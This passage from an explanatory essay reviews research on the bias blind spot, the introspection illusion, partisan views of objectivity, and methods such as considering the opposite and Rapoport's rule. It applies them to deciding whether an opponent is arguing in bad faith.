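The students admitted to some bias, since 5 on the scale meant "somewhat", but they thought other people had more. The gap was smaller when they compared themselves with classmates, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. On the ordinary failings, the students thought they were slightly worse than their classmates, though that difference could be due to chance.

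In Hidden Brain's *Mind Reading 2.0*, Pronin recalled how people reacted to a description of the halo effect, in which an attractive person seems good in every other way too. They said they saw it "all the time" but thought they did it much less themselves.

The wish to look good doesn't fully explain why people deny their biases, because they admit to procrastinating. Pronin and her colleagues think this is because people notice when they procrastinate but seldom notice when a handsome face sways them. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport claimed to be less prone than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice, but about equally prone to those that people eventually notice. But the rarely noticed biases were mostly also the ones that reflect badly on people, so the survey couldn't separate lack of awareness from the wish to look good. Pronin and her colleagues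 suspect that each reinforces the other, because people try to get rid of the faults they can see and forgive the ones they can't get rid of.

### After hearing about the bias

The researchers also tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other students on six traits, including objectivity and deceptiveness, and 79 of them (87%) rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70% to 80% of people do this, and said how they would score on the most objective measures available.

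Only 24% of the 79 people who had rated themselves better than average thought that objective measures would be less flattering, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. The researchers reckoned that at most 46 of the 91 participants could really have been better than average. More than half of a group can be better than average if a few members are much worse, but that is unlikely to explain why 87% rated themselves that way.

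In the last experiment, people judged themselves and somebody else on the same evidence. Twenty pairs of students who had never met took a sham test of "social intelligence". The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had scored well and the other that they had scored badly. In 15 pairs, the student given the good score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. All the students then read that people tend to trust tests they do well on, and saw their own and their partner's scores and opinions of the test.

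Within those 15 pairs, people thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion (4.30 out of 7) more than their own (3.57). When the researchers asked instead how much each opinion reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. The experiment is small, but it resembles a quarrel more closely than the surveys do, because each person was judging somebody who had disagreed with them.

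### Looking inward

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross attribute the blind spot to people using different evidence to judge themselves and others. When people wonder whether they have been biased, they examine their own thoughts and feelings. Most biases work outside awareness, so people find nothing and conclude that they were fair. They can't examine anyone else's thoughts, so they judge others by their conduct and circumstances. If a committee member votes for a contract that will enrich her brother, other people will suspect bias whatever reasons she gives, while she may remember only those reasons.

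The three psychologists call this misplaced faith in introspection the introspection illusion. People can usually report what they were thinking, but often can't tell what caused them to think it. Pronin (2009), in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, describes a classic experiment in which college students watched an interview with an instructor who had an unfamiliar accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant. The students didn't realise that his manner had affected this judgement, and confidently claimed that the accent had made them like or dislike him.

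Looking inward can also mislead people into thinking they have been fair. In research that Pronin, Gilovich and Ross review, people thought they were less likely than others to judge someone's character too hastily, partly because they believed they had tried harder to correct their first impressions. People often feel they reached a conclusion in spite of their wishes.

Showing a bias may even make people more certain that they haven't shown one. In another experiment from the same review, some people rated themselves against their peers, while others only imagined doing so. Those who made the ratings were less willing to accept that a wish to look good had influenced them. This held even when the researchers counted only the people whose ratings were too flattering.

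People can sometimes predict their own behavior better from general knowledge of human nature than from what they believe about themselves. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students to predict how many flowers they and other students would buy to support a campus charity. The students expected self-interest to affect other people's generosity much more than their own. Their predictions about others were roughly right, but they were wrong about themselves.

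### Trusting only one's own introspection

People might judge themselves by introspection and others by behavior only because they can't see into other minds. To test whether people also think their own introspection is worth more, Pronin and her colleagues asked Harvard students to compare two ways of checking for self-serving bias: looking at internal information and considering how people in general behave. The students said looking inward would be more useful for checking themselves. But they recommended general knowledge of how people behave for an average Harvard student doing the same self-check, even though that student would have had just as much access to their own thoughts.

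People apply the same double standard to experience. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross report that varsity athletes and casual players each thought their own group membership brought more insight and less bias on a relevant issue than the other group's did. White and minority students showed the same pattern, as did Arab and Jewish students. Ben would probably say that watching a council close a library taught him what such sentences mean, while Ana thinks the experience has biased his judgement.

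Disagreement makes the difference larger. In a further study, Stanford students gave their views on ten issues, such as capital punishment, and then read another student's answers. The more they disagreed with the other student, the less they thought that student's views rested on good reasons (a correlation of −0.58). Disagreement was much more weakly correlated with seeing bias in the other student's views (0.18). So people seem to have trouble crediting opponents with good reasons more than they look for bad ones.

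### Teaching people about introspection

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Matthew Kugler asked one group of Harvard students how prone they were to certain biases and another group how prone the average Harvard student was. Students who judged themselves said they had relied mostly on "getting inside" their own heads, while those who judged other students relied mostly on how people generally behave. According to an early report of the results, the more students relied on getting inside a head, whether their own or another student's, the less bias they found.

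Pronin and Kugler also tested whether teaching people about the limits of introspection would remove the blind spot. Students read an article, "Unaware of Our Unawareness", about research on how much people do automatically. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes, students who read it did not show the bias blind spot.

This supports Pronin's explanation, because changing what people believe about introspection changed how they rated themselves against others. But the evidence is a secondhand summary of one experiment, and the summary describes only ratings. Students could close the gap by rating themselves as more biased or other people as less biased, and neither would prove that they could notice the next time they misjudged someone.

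*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) repeated the question about strategies with 404 Canadians and Americans and got a weaker result. Participants said they had relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when rating themselves (4.67 against 4.38 out of 7), and this preference was only somewhat stronger when they rated others (4.80 against 4.35). People who favoured introspection more for themselves than for others had larger blind spots, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in blind spot size.

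Introspection may therefore matter less than Pronin and Kugler's results suggest. The method is poorly suited to settling the question, though, because both teams asked people to report how they had reached a judgement, which people aren't good at if the theory is right.

### Whether intelligence helps

Being clever or thoughtful does not seem to help people spot their own biases. In a 2012 study by Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich, summarised by Mandel and colleagues, people who scored higher on college entrance tests or on measures of reflective and open-minded thinking had slightly larger blind spots. They were not generally less prone to the biases in question, so they had no good grounds for thinking they were exceptions.

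In *Bias blind spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a scale covering fourteen biases. A person's score is the average difference between how biased they think the average American is and how biased they think they are. The researchers found no relation between this score and verbal entrance test results, and a small negative relation with mathematics results. Participants in both studies reported their own test results, which they may have misremembered or exaggerated.

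Mandel and colleagues avoided that problem by giving people a short reasoning test. In both of their experiments, with 653 and 404 participants, higher scorers had larger blind spots. The correlation was 0.20 each time, so test scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in blind spot size. The larger blind spots came from higher scorers rating themselves as less biased in the first experiment and rating other people as more biased in the second.

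The second experiment also tested people for the biases themselves. Higher scorers were less prone to three of the six, including judging a decision by how it turned out, but this didn't explain their larger blind spots. With one exception, people who thought they were less prone to a bias than others were no less likely to show it.

The link between intelligence and a larger blind spot is too weak and inconsistent to predict much about any individual. But none of the three teams found that intelligence does much to reduce the blind spot, so Ana can't assume that being a careful thinker protects her from it.

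### Whether the gap is a mistake

Pronin and colleagues' samples were small, with 24 to 91 people each. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the studies with much larger samples, and published their plans before collecting the data. Their main analyses covered 969 people, most of them Americans recruited online and the rest students in Hong Kong. Participants again thought they were less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect.

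Unlike the original students, participants in the replication also thought they had fewer ordinary failings than others, by about a third of a standard deviation. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. People can easily notice their own procrastination, so the new result suggests that self-flattery plays a larger part than Pronin and colleagues believed. Lack of awareness may still explain the rest, because the gap between how people rated themselves and others was clearly larger for biases than for failings.

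A person who claims to be less biased than average may be right, but a whole group can't be less biased than its own average. If the Stanford students had all judged accurately, their average self-rating would have matched their average rating of a typical classmate. Instead it was 0.8 points lower, so they must have underestimated their own bias, overestimated their classmates', or both.

The flower experiment suggests that people misjudge themselves, and other research suggests that they misjudge others too. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross cite a study in which people overestimated how much money would influence other people's decisions to give blood. In the experiments on politicians who lied or misled, partisans overestimated how far both parties would excuse their own side.

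Mandel and colleagues propose that the questionnaire produces much of the gap between how people rate themselves and others. Participants read that people show a certain tendency, then are asked whether the average person shows it. A cooperative participant will say yes, because they have just read that people do. They have not been told whether they show it themselves, so they have more freedom in that rating. As this account predicts, ratings of oneself varied more than ratings of others in both of the researchers' experiments. In the first, 74% of people rated others above the middle of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves that high.

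A detail of the 2002 surveys also fits this explanation. The descriptions in the first survey began with what psychologists had claimed about "people", while those in the second said "some people", and the gap fell from 1.44 points to 0.80. But the researchers also replaced the average American with the average classmate, so it is unclear how much the wording mattered.

But the questionnaire can't easily explain the results of the experiment with pairs, because those students had read the same description of the bias as their partners and were judging a specific opinion from a specific person. They may have been partly right to see more bias in their partners, though. Most of the gap came from the students who had done well. They rated their own score's influence at 3.67 and their unsuccessful partner's at 5.00, while the unsuccessful students gave nearly equal ratings. The unsuccessful students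 had taken more extreme positions on the test's validity, rating it 2.13 on average on a scale with a midpoint of 4, compared with 4.53 for the successful students. Knowing who was more biased would require the opinions of people who had taken the test without receiving a score.

Surveys about the "average" person may also be a poor guide to quarrels between people who know each other. *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how people attribute bias to those they know and feel strongly about, as Ana does about Ben.

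### One's own side in the 2016 election

People can trust their side's objectivity as much as their own. In *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election* (2020), Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross followed supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump through the 2016 presidential debates. They surveyed 870 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk on the day of the first debate, 696 of them the next day, and 509 after the final debate, more than three weeks later.

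Participants first rated how much each of seven influences had affected the average supporter of each candidate. Three were respectable, such as knowledge of facts and history, and four were not, such as propaganda and self-interest. The researchers subtracted the average rating of the second kind from that of the first, so a score above zero meant that participants thought a group had mostly good reasons.

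| Who was judging | Whose supporters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Trump supporters | Their own candidate's | +1.24 |
| Clinton and Trump supporters | The other candidate's | −3.00 |
| Undecided voters | Clinton's | −1.52 |
| Undecided voters | Trump's | −1.93 |

Undecided voters thought both camps were mostly biased. Compared with them, partisans were about 1.3 points harsher on their opponents and about 3 points kinder to their allies. Undecided voters may have been cynical about everyone who had made a choice. But if their judgments are a fair baseline, partisans err more by excusing their own side than by condemning the other.

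Schwalbe and colleagues used the gap between the two partisan scores to measure how much more objective people thought their own side was. They then compared people one standard deviation above and below the average gap:

- About 91% of those with a large gap said that their candidate had won the debates, against 64% of those with a small one.
- An estimated 1.1% of those with a large gap changed sides or became undecided over the period, against 15.4%.
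- When choosing a book that they might win in a lottery, 15.9% of those with a large gap picked one favouring the other candidate, against 40.2%.

People with a large gap also came to support their candidate slightly more strongly, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. Support fell by 0.11 points among those with a small gap, though that drop could be due to chance. Both changes were small, but most people had already made up their minds.

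### What the election study can show about cause

Because the researchers measured beliefs about objectivity first, the later change in support can't have caused them. But something else could have caused both. For example, someone who spends every evening with partisan news and like-minded friends may come to think the other side is deluded and also grow more committed to their candidate. Schwalbe and colleagues say they can't make causal claims from their data.

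The researchers adjusted for how strongly people supported their candidate at the start, and the link between the gap and later support became stronger. But they measured initial support with a single question, on which supporters could say only that they leaned towards a candidate or supported them strongly or very strongly. The measure of objectivity combined fourteen ratings, so it may have captured fine differences in partisanship that the single question missed, and those differences could explain the later change. However, the link also remained when the researchers adjusted for how badly people rated their opponents' character, which is a sensitive measure of hostility. The beliefs about objectivity therefore probably help predict later support beyond what partisanship explains, though the evidence is far from decisive.

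The sample was also limited to people who promised to watch the first debate, and the analysis over time included only the 59% who completed all three surveys.

A second study, two days before the election, randomly assigned about 1,700 people to read a blog post by a fictitious author who supported either Clinton or Trump. Undecided voters thought the two authors were about equally objective. Partisans rated the author's objectivity at +2.66 on average when he supported their candidate and −1.57 when he supported the other one. Because of the random assignment, the candidate he endorsed must have caused the difference, although the posts also made different arguments.

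In this study too, people who thought their own side was more objective strengthened their support after reading. But the researchers hadn't assigned that belief at random. To show that the belief caused this, they would have to change it in some participants and see whether their support changed, much as Pronin and Kugler did with beliefs about introspection.

### Checking one's motives before accusing someone

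None of these researchers asked people about accusations of bad faith, so this is an inference from their results. Suppose Ana asks herself, before she writes to the newsletter, whether she is being fair to Ben. She finds that she wants the library to survive, that she doesn't enjoy quarrelling with him, and that she gave him the benefit of the doubt the first time. All of this may be true, but it would also be true if she were biased. If she has forgotten that Ben once corrected an exaggerated repair bill, searching her conscience won't remind her, because she has no sense that anything is missing. She may well come away more confident than before, like the people who had just flattered themselves on a questionnaire.

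Ana's conduct would be better evidence. A neighbour might have noticed that she never questions what her friends say about Ben. Ana is unlikely to look for that, since she already feels she has checked.

Ben can search his conscience too, and he is more likely to learn something useful, because lying involves knowing that what one says is untrue, and people can usually report what they were thinking. So he is well placed to know whether he misrepresented Ana on purpose, though not whether his memories of the other library affected what he heard. Ana discounts his introspection about lying, even though introspection is fairly good at detecting it, and trusts her own introspection about bias, which is much harder to detect that way.

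A person who suspects her opponent of distorting a claim has some reason to discount his assurance that he meant no harm, because a liar would say the same. But her own clear conscience is not evidence that he is lying.

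## What makes judgements about an opponent's good faith more accurate?

Ana can sincerely believe she is judging Ben fairly and be wrong, and resolving to be fairer probably won't help her much. The methods that work better usually give people a specific question to ask themselves or a fact they lacked. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on how people weigh evidence, value lawsuits and see whole political parties, so we have to infer how well they would work on accusations of bad faith.

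Being more lenient with opponents does not by itself make judgements about them more accurate. In the invented example of a judge who reads 100 distorted and 100 faithful restatements by opponents, the judge wrongly flags 30 faithful ones and misses 30 distortions. If the judge were as lenient with opponents as with allies, false accusations would fall to about 15, but missed distortions would rise to about 50, raising the total from 60 errors to about 65. The judge would be no better at telling distorted restatements from faithful ones, though the change might still be worth making because a false accusation can do more harm than a missed distortion.

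### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared asking people to be fair with giving them a method for being fair. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes one of that study's two experiments, in which people with strong views on the death penalty read evidence about whether it deters murder. In an earlier version, the views of people on both sides had become more extreme whichever way the evidence pointed.

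This time the researchers told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The first group was as biased as people had been in the earlier experiment. The second group no longer favoured the studies they agreed with, and their views did not become more extreme.

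These results suggest that the people told to be fair meant to be, but had no method for doing it. That fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people don't notice that they have searched for only half of the evidence. Being told to be fair doesn't help them find the other half, but imagining the opposite result makes them look for it.

The other experiment is closer to judging Ben because it examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. There too, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair did. However, Lord and colleagues' two experiments had only 150 participants in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

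### When people have a case to win

Lawsuits are a harder test because each side wants to win. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, built on two experiments from the 1990s that used the file of a real motorcycle accident. Researchers randomly assigned students to be the plaintiff or the defendant and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Everyone read the same file, but in the first experiment the plaintiffs' predictions averaged $14,527 higher than the defendants', a large gap given that the award was $30,560.

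The second experiment added a remedy. Half of the 98 business students read that people in their position tend to overrate their own case, then listed the weaknesses of their own case. The gap between the two sides' predictions was over $20,000 without this exercise and under $5,000 with it. The students then negotiated in pairs for half an hour. Among pairs who had not done the exercise, 35% failed to settle, compared with 4% of those who had.

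Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar exercise on 468 American law students acting as lawyers for the two sides. The exercise again reduced bias in their predictions, even among students who strongly disliked ambiguity, but it did not remove bias from their views of a fair settlement.

The difference may matter for accusations of bad faith. Whether Ben understood Ana is a question of fact, like what the judge awarded, while how much blame he deserves is more like the question of what settlement would be fair. Listing the weaknesses in her case might therefore help Ana see that he could have misunderstood her, but leave her just as sure that he behaved badly.

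The remedy may also work less well when the stakes are real. It didn't work when other researchers tried it on practising lawyers predicting the results of their own cases. The researchers suggested that people resist such exercises more when they care about the outcome. Offering money may not be a reliable alternative. A small prize made partisans' guesses about their opponents' motives more accurate, but an offer of 100 euros did not reduce bias among students predicting the verdict in a simulated criminal trial.

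Teaching people to consider the opposite without being prompted is harder still. *'Consider the Opposite'* (Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues, 2020) tested ways of training students to avoid confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Students given different kinds of feedback did no better or worse than each other on new kinds of problem. Longer courses may do better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared students who had a semester of training with students in philosophy classes without it. The trained students had smaller biases on every reasoning rule except the one about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck due. The effects were over 0.80 standard deviations and lasted up to 16 months. These were general reasoning problems, though, and students may still make the same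 errors when someone misquotes them.

### Hearing opponents' reasons

Another approach is to show people why their opponents believe what they do. Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to opposing reasons reduces negative impressions of ideological opponents*, found that people assume opponents are less likely than allies to have good reasons. The more strongly people believed this, the more likely they were to say that their opponents lacked intelligence and moral character. Reading arguments for the opposing position gave people a better impression of those who held it.

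Reading opponents' arguments should make some accusations of bad faith less tempting. Someone who can't think of an honest reason for a view is likely to look for a dishonest one, and Yeomans's research on Obamacare suggests that people know their opponents' arguments poorly. But a better impression of opponents isn't necessarily more accurate. Researchers probably choose clearer arguments than most opponents would give, so readers could end up overrating the people who hold the view.

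Hearing both sides can also harden opinions. In earlier work, Stanley and other colleagues showed people many reasons for and against a political position. People rated the reasons on their own side more favourably, and many who didn't change their minds became more confident that they were right. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides*, a 2018 field experiment that paid people to follow opposing views on social media made them more polarised. A social media feed mixes arguments with boasts, jokes and insults, which may be why it had a different effect from a page of reasons.

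### Correcting false beliefs about the other side

Accurate figures might help if people suspect their opponents because they have a false picture of them. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) asked partisans how much they supported political violence and how much they thought the average opponent did. The partisans' guesses about opponents were between 245% and 442% too high. If the true average had been 10 out of 100, they would have guessed between about 35 and 54.

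Mernyk and colleagues then showed some people the real figure beside their own guess. This reduced people's own support for violence by 34% and their willingness to take part in it by 44%, and the researchers still found an effect about a month later. The correction worked best on people whose guesses had been furthest off. These are large percentage drops from a low starting level, though, because almost all partisans already reject political violence. The correction did not change how much people disliked the other party.

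Other trials found similar effects. *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions* reports three studies with 4,154 participants, in which American partisans overestimated how much their opponents saw them as less than human. Correcting this made them less inclined to see their opponents that way, and the effect lasted at least a week. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research in which Jewish and Arab citizens learned that the other group overwhelmingly opposed violence, and then opposed violence more strongly themselves. Lees and Cikara corrected beliefs about opponents' dislike, but detected no effect after a week.

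More recent research is less encouraging. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information, as they usually would outside a laboratory. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) found, in survey data from 9,810 people, that beliefs about the other party varied a great deal over time. It estimates that, for many people, these swings would overwhelm the effect of any correction within a month. The paper also reviewed 67 statistical tests from twelve earlier studies and judged the evidence weak.

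In experiments with 2,846 people, Dias and colleagues changed what participants believed about the other party's members, policies and support for undemocratic practices. This had no consistent effect on participants' animosity, or on their own support for violence or undemocratic practices.

The successful trials may have worked because they mostly corrected one belief and then measured a closely related attitude, though Dias and colleagues did the same with undemocratic practices and found no consistent effect. The safest conclusion is that accurate figures can correct a belief about a group, at least briefly, but may not change other attitudes.

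The belief most relevant to suspicions of bad faith is that opponents are untrustworthy. Wang and Cohn (2025), in *Affective Polarization*, planned an experiment on this with 1,600 Americans. They measured trustworthiness with a game in which one player can send another 25 cents. The researchers triple it, bringing the second player's total to a dollar, and the second player decides how much to give back.

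Frawley-Panyard (2026) reports in *Can Knowing the Truth Bring Us Closer Together* that Democrats and Republicans were about equally trustworthy and did equally well on a test of reasoning, but people thought their own party was about 20% better on both. Learning the true results reduced this perceived gap by more than 60%, though people still felt much warmer towards their own party.

A correction like this could change how people judge a particular opponent. In the worked example, the accuser thought that 20% of opponents and 5% of allies were dishonest. If the correction cut that 15-point gap by 60%, lowering the figure for opponents to 11%, the accuser would think an opponent who produced one odd restatement was 27% likely to be dishonest, rather than 43%. This assumes that a belief about returning money carries over to honesty in argument, which the experiment did not involve.

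### Taking the opponent's perspective

Perspective-taking can backfire by making people less open to an opponent's view. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes online experiments by Catapano and colleagues in which people thought of arguments for a view they opposed. Those who also imagined the perspective of somebody who held the view became less open to it, and their arguments appealed to that person's values instead of their own. When the imagined person shared their values, perspective-taking made them more open.

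For example, a supporter of refugees who imagines being B might think of arguments about national security, which don't persuade her. If she instead looked for the best objections to her own view, she might think of the shortage of housing for refugees who have already arrived, and take that more seriously. In the experiments, people who only generated arguments for the other side, without imagining anyone, seemed to become more receptive.

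However, being open to a view differs from judging accurately the person who holds it. The supporter of refugees may find the security argument weak and still learn that B could sincerely believe it, which she needs to know before accusing B of pretending. Perspective-taking may not help here either, since it did not change how Waytz's Israeli participants explained Palestinians' motives.

### Liking opponents more and judging them better

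Voelkel et al. (2024) tested 25 treatments on partisans in one very large study, and 23 of them reduced animosity towards the other party. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, and only five reduced support for violence. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* describes another experiment, in which partisans became less hostile after reading that empathy for opponents makes people more persuasive. It also reports that "historicist thinking" (considering how someone's past shaped them) reduces animosity.

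*Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether less dislike of the other party leads to better judgement, using 785 Americans who shared political news on Facebook or Twitter. They played a money game with a fictional partner from the other party, who gave them either $8 or nothing in each of two rounds, and they read that their own party was a reason for the decision. Half of them then judged whether one headline was accurate, as a reminder to think about truth. Finally, everyone said how likely they would be to share a set of true and false headlines.

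The generous partner made people less polarised, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but no better at preferring true headlines to false ones. The estimated difference was −0.01 points on a six-point scale, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 0.12 points. The accuracy reminder improved people's choices by 0.14 points, but that result is fragile because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

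This result doesn't rule out that hostility harms judgement, because the game reduced dislike only slightly and the researchers measured what people would share, not what they believed. When Kim made partisans more hostile, they gave unwelcome evidence about half as much weight. But liking opponents better doesn't necessarily make people judge them more accurately, so remedies that improve feelings need a separate test of accuracy. Considering the opposite has the best evidence of improving accuracy, since it made people weigh evidence more evenly and reduced bias in their predictions. Corrections can make people's beliefs about a group more accurate. The other remedies mainly change how people feel or, in the case of teaching students the limits of introspection, how biased they think they are.

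Warmer feelings may still help indirectly, by making people more willing to talk to an opponent, so that they can ask what the opponent meant. In the experiment on trustworthiness, people wanted to be paid about a dollar more for a ten-minute anonymous chat with an opponent than with an ally. Learning the facts narrowed the difference by roughly 30%.

### Restating a view until its owner accepts it

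The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed that people in a debate should state their opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction before arguing against it. Dennett turned this into a procedure known as Rapoport's rule. The critic first restates the view so well that the opponent wishes they had put it that way, then lists any points of agreement and anything they have learned from the opponent, and only then criticises.

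Younis found that following the rule may not win over bystanders. But it can help people avoid mistakes, because it exposes a misunderstanding to the person best placed to correct it. If Ben had said at the meeting, "So you want to close the library?", Ana would have told him about the roof repairs. Ana could also use the rule by saying to Ben, "You think shorter hours will drive readers away until the council shuts the building." If he agrees, she knows that he was making a prediction, even if he worded it as though it were her aim.

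The rule also lets an opponent reject an accurate summary because it sounds bad, or abandon what they said earlier. Since people's earlier words still bind them, as Walton argues, the critic should keep the exact quotation as well as the agreed summary. The rule can't be applied to opponents who are absent, or to a group with no one who can speak for all its members.

### When charity distorts a view

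Dennett's first step can also lead a critic to misstate a view. If the critic improves the view until its owner wishes they had thought of it, the result may be something the owner never said. Aikin and Casey object to this kind of "iron man" because it also misleads people about the state of the argument, by letting in arguments that aren't worth hearing. A straw man has the opposite effect of shutting out worthwhile arguments.

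Their clearest example is the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets soldiers' funerals with signs saying the deaths are God's punishment for tolerating homosexuality. Sally says people should ignore the church. Priscilla replies that its members are really suggesting that a nation's fate depends on the moral fibre of its people. This idea may be interesting, but it has little to do with the signs, and it makes it seem that Sally dismissed a serious argument.

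Improving somebody's argument isn't always wrong. In another of their examples, a student objects clumsily to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, and the professor restates the objection as a well-known criticism. The student probably didn't mean that, but the new version shows him how to contribute. Aikin and Casey think an iron man is a fault in four situations:

- The argument is clearly unlikely to be relevant or successful, however much one improves it.
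- Improving and answering it would take more time than there is, and other issues matter more.
- Answering this speaker would encourage more badly formed arguments.
- The improved version makes earlier critics look as though they attacked a straw man.

The last situation matters most for accusations of bad faith, because being generous to one person can lead to a false accusation against another. Jim Hoft did this when he improved Eric Cantor's claim about taxes and called Lesley Stahl dishonest. Judging whether someone distorted a claim requires the claim as it was originally made. The best version is useful later, for deciding whether the claim is true.

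Charity also does more harm when the other person is acting in bad faith. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey warn that some people online want only to take over a discussion, and that thoughtful replies encourage them. They cite evidence that readers who see rude or irrelevant comments under an article remember the article less accurately.

People who hear out an opponent may also lose their friends' good opinion. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* describes an experiment in which participants read about John, who was either willing or unwilling to follow the social media account of Sam, a member of the opposite party. Between 55% and 60% of participants found Sam immoral and thought badly of John for being receptive. Those who did not find Sam immoral did not mind. So people are most likely to lose standing for hearing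 out an opponent when their own side already doubts the opponent's character.

It makes sense to give a speaker the benefit of the doubt at first, because asking what they meant or correcting a mistake takes only a minute. But someone who has already corrected the same speaker five times will learn little from a sixth attempt.

### A check before making the accusation

A short check can test each of the three judgements in an accusation of bad faith, but nobody has tested the check as a whole.

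| Step | What it helps to settle | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the original words in context | What the claim was | Indirect. Younis's readers could tell distorted from faithful restatements when asked to compare them with the original. |
| Ask the speaker whether the restatement is fair | Whether it departs from the claim | Sensible, but without a direct test |
| List innocent explanations | Why it departs | Indirect. Listing weaknesses in their own case made law students' predictions less biased. |
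| Ask whether one would excuse an ally's identical words | Whether the judge has a double standard | The strongest. It closely resembles considering the opposite, but Lord and colleagues did not test it on accusations of bad faith. |

The second step needs adjusting when the accuser is the original speaker. Ana already knows that Ben's version isn't what she meant, and her certainty is part of the problem. She should ask Ben what he took her to mean, or ask a neighbour who was at the meeting how the sentence sounded to them.

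Research on guessing what other people are thinking gives this step a little support. *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* reports that feedback on such guesses made people less confident in them. The researchers suggest that less confident people might ask members of another group for their views instead of assuming them. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that more accurate guesses change how people behave towards each other.

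The fourth step can go wrong in two ways. People may sincerely but wrongly predict that they would treat an ally just as strictly, since they are poor at seeing their own biases. Recalling what one did when a friend actually garbled an opponent's view is safer. Different verdicts also don't always reveal a double standard, because the accuser may have good reason to trust the ally more, as in the worked example.

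### The refugee exchange again

Suppose A and B, the speakers in the refugee exchange, were real neighbours, and a reader who agrees with A was about to accuse B of bad faith. If the reader quoted both speakers' exact words, they would see that A never mentioned borders and that B never said A wanted to let everyone in. The reader would then have a reason to doubt that B was restating A's claim at all.

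Asking A and B could settle that. A would probably say that "let everyone in" is not a fair summary. But if B answers, "I wasn't summarising, I just want checks as well", then B wasn't restating A's claim and so didn't distort it. If B says, "That's what A is asking for", then B has misrepresented A, and A can explain what "help" meant. People watching on television or reading an old newspaper column can't ask, so they should keep their verdict conditional.

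If B did misrepresent A, the reader still has to explain why. B's words fit innocent explanations, such as careless reading or the vagueness of "help", as well as they fit deliberate distortion. The reader needs to notice this but doesn't have to believe any of the innocent explanations.

Finally, the reader imagines a volunteer at a refugee charity giving A exactly the same reply as B. Most supporters of refugees would probably take this as a practical worry about keeping the public's trust. If an ally seems unlikely to say that, an example with the sides reversed may work better. Suppose an opponent says, "We need proper checks on people who come here", and a friend replies, "We can't just shut the door on everyone fleeing a war." The friend has similarly stretched a modest claim, and the reader may well not have noticed.

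The reader could fairly tell B that the reply makes A sound more extreme than A was, but the evidence doesn't yet support a charge of bad faith. The charge would be stronger if A explained that "help" meant money for camps abroad and B still said a week later that A wants open borders. Vagueness and careless reading would no longer explain the mistake, and the reader probably wouldn't excuse a friend who made it. B might still believe that A's policy would eventually lead to open borders, so it would be worth asking B whether open borders are what A wants or what B thinks will happen.
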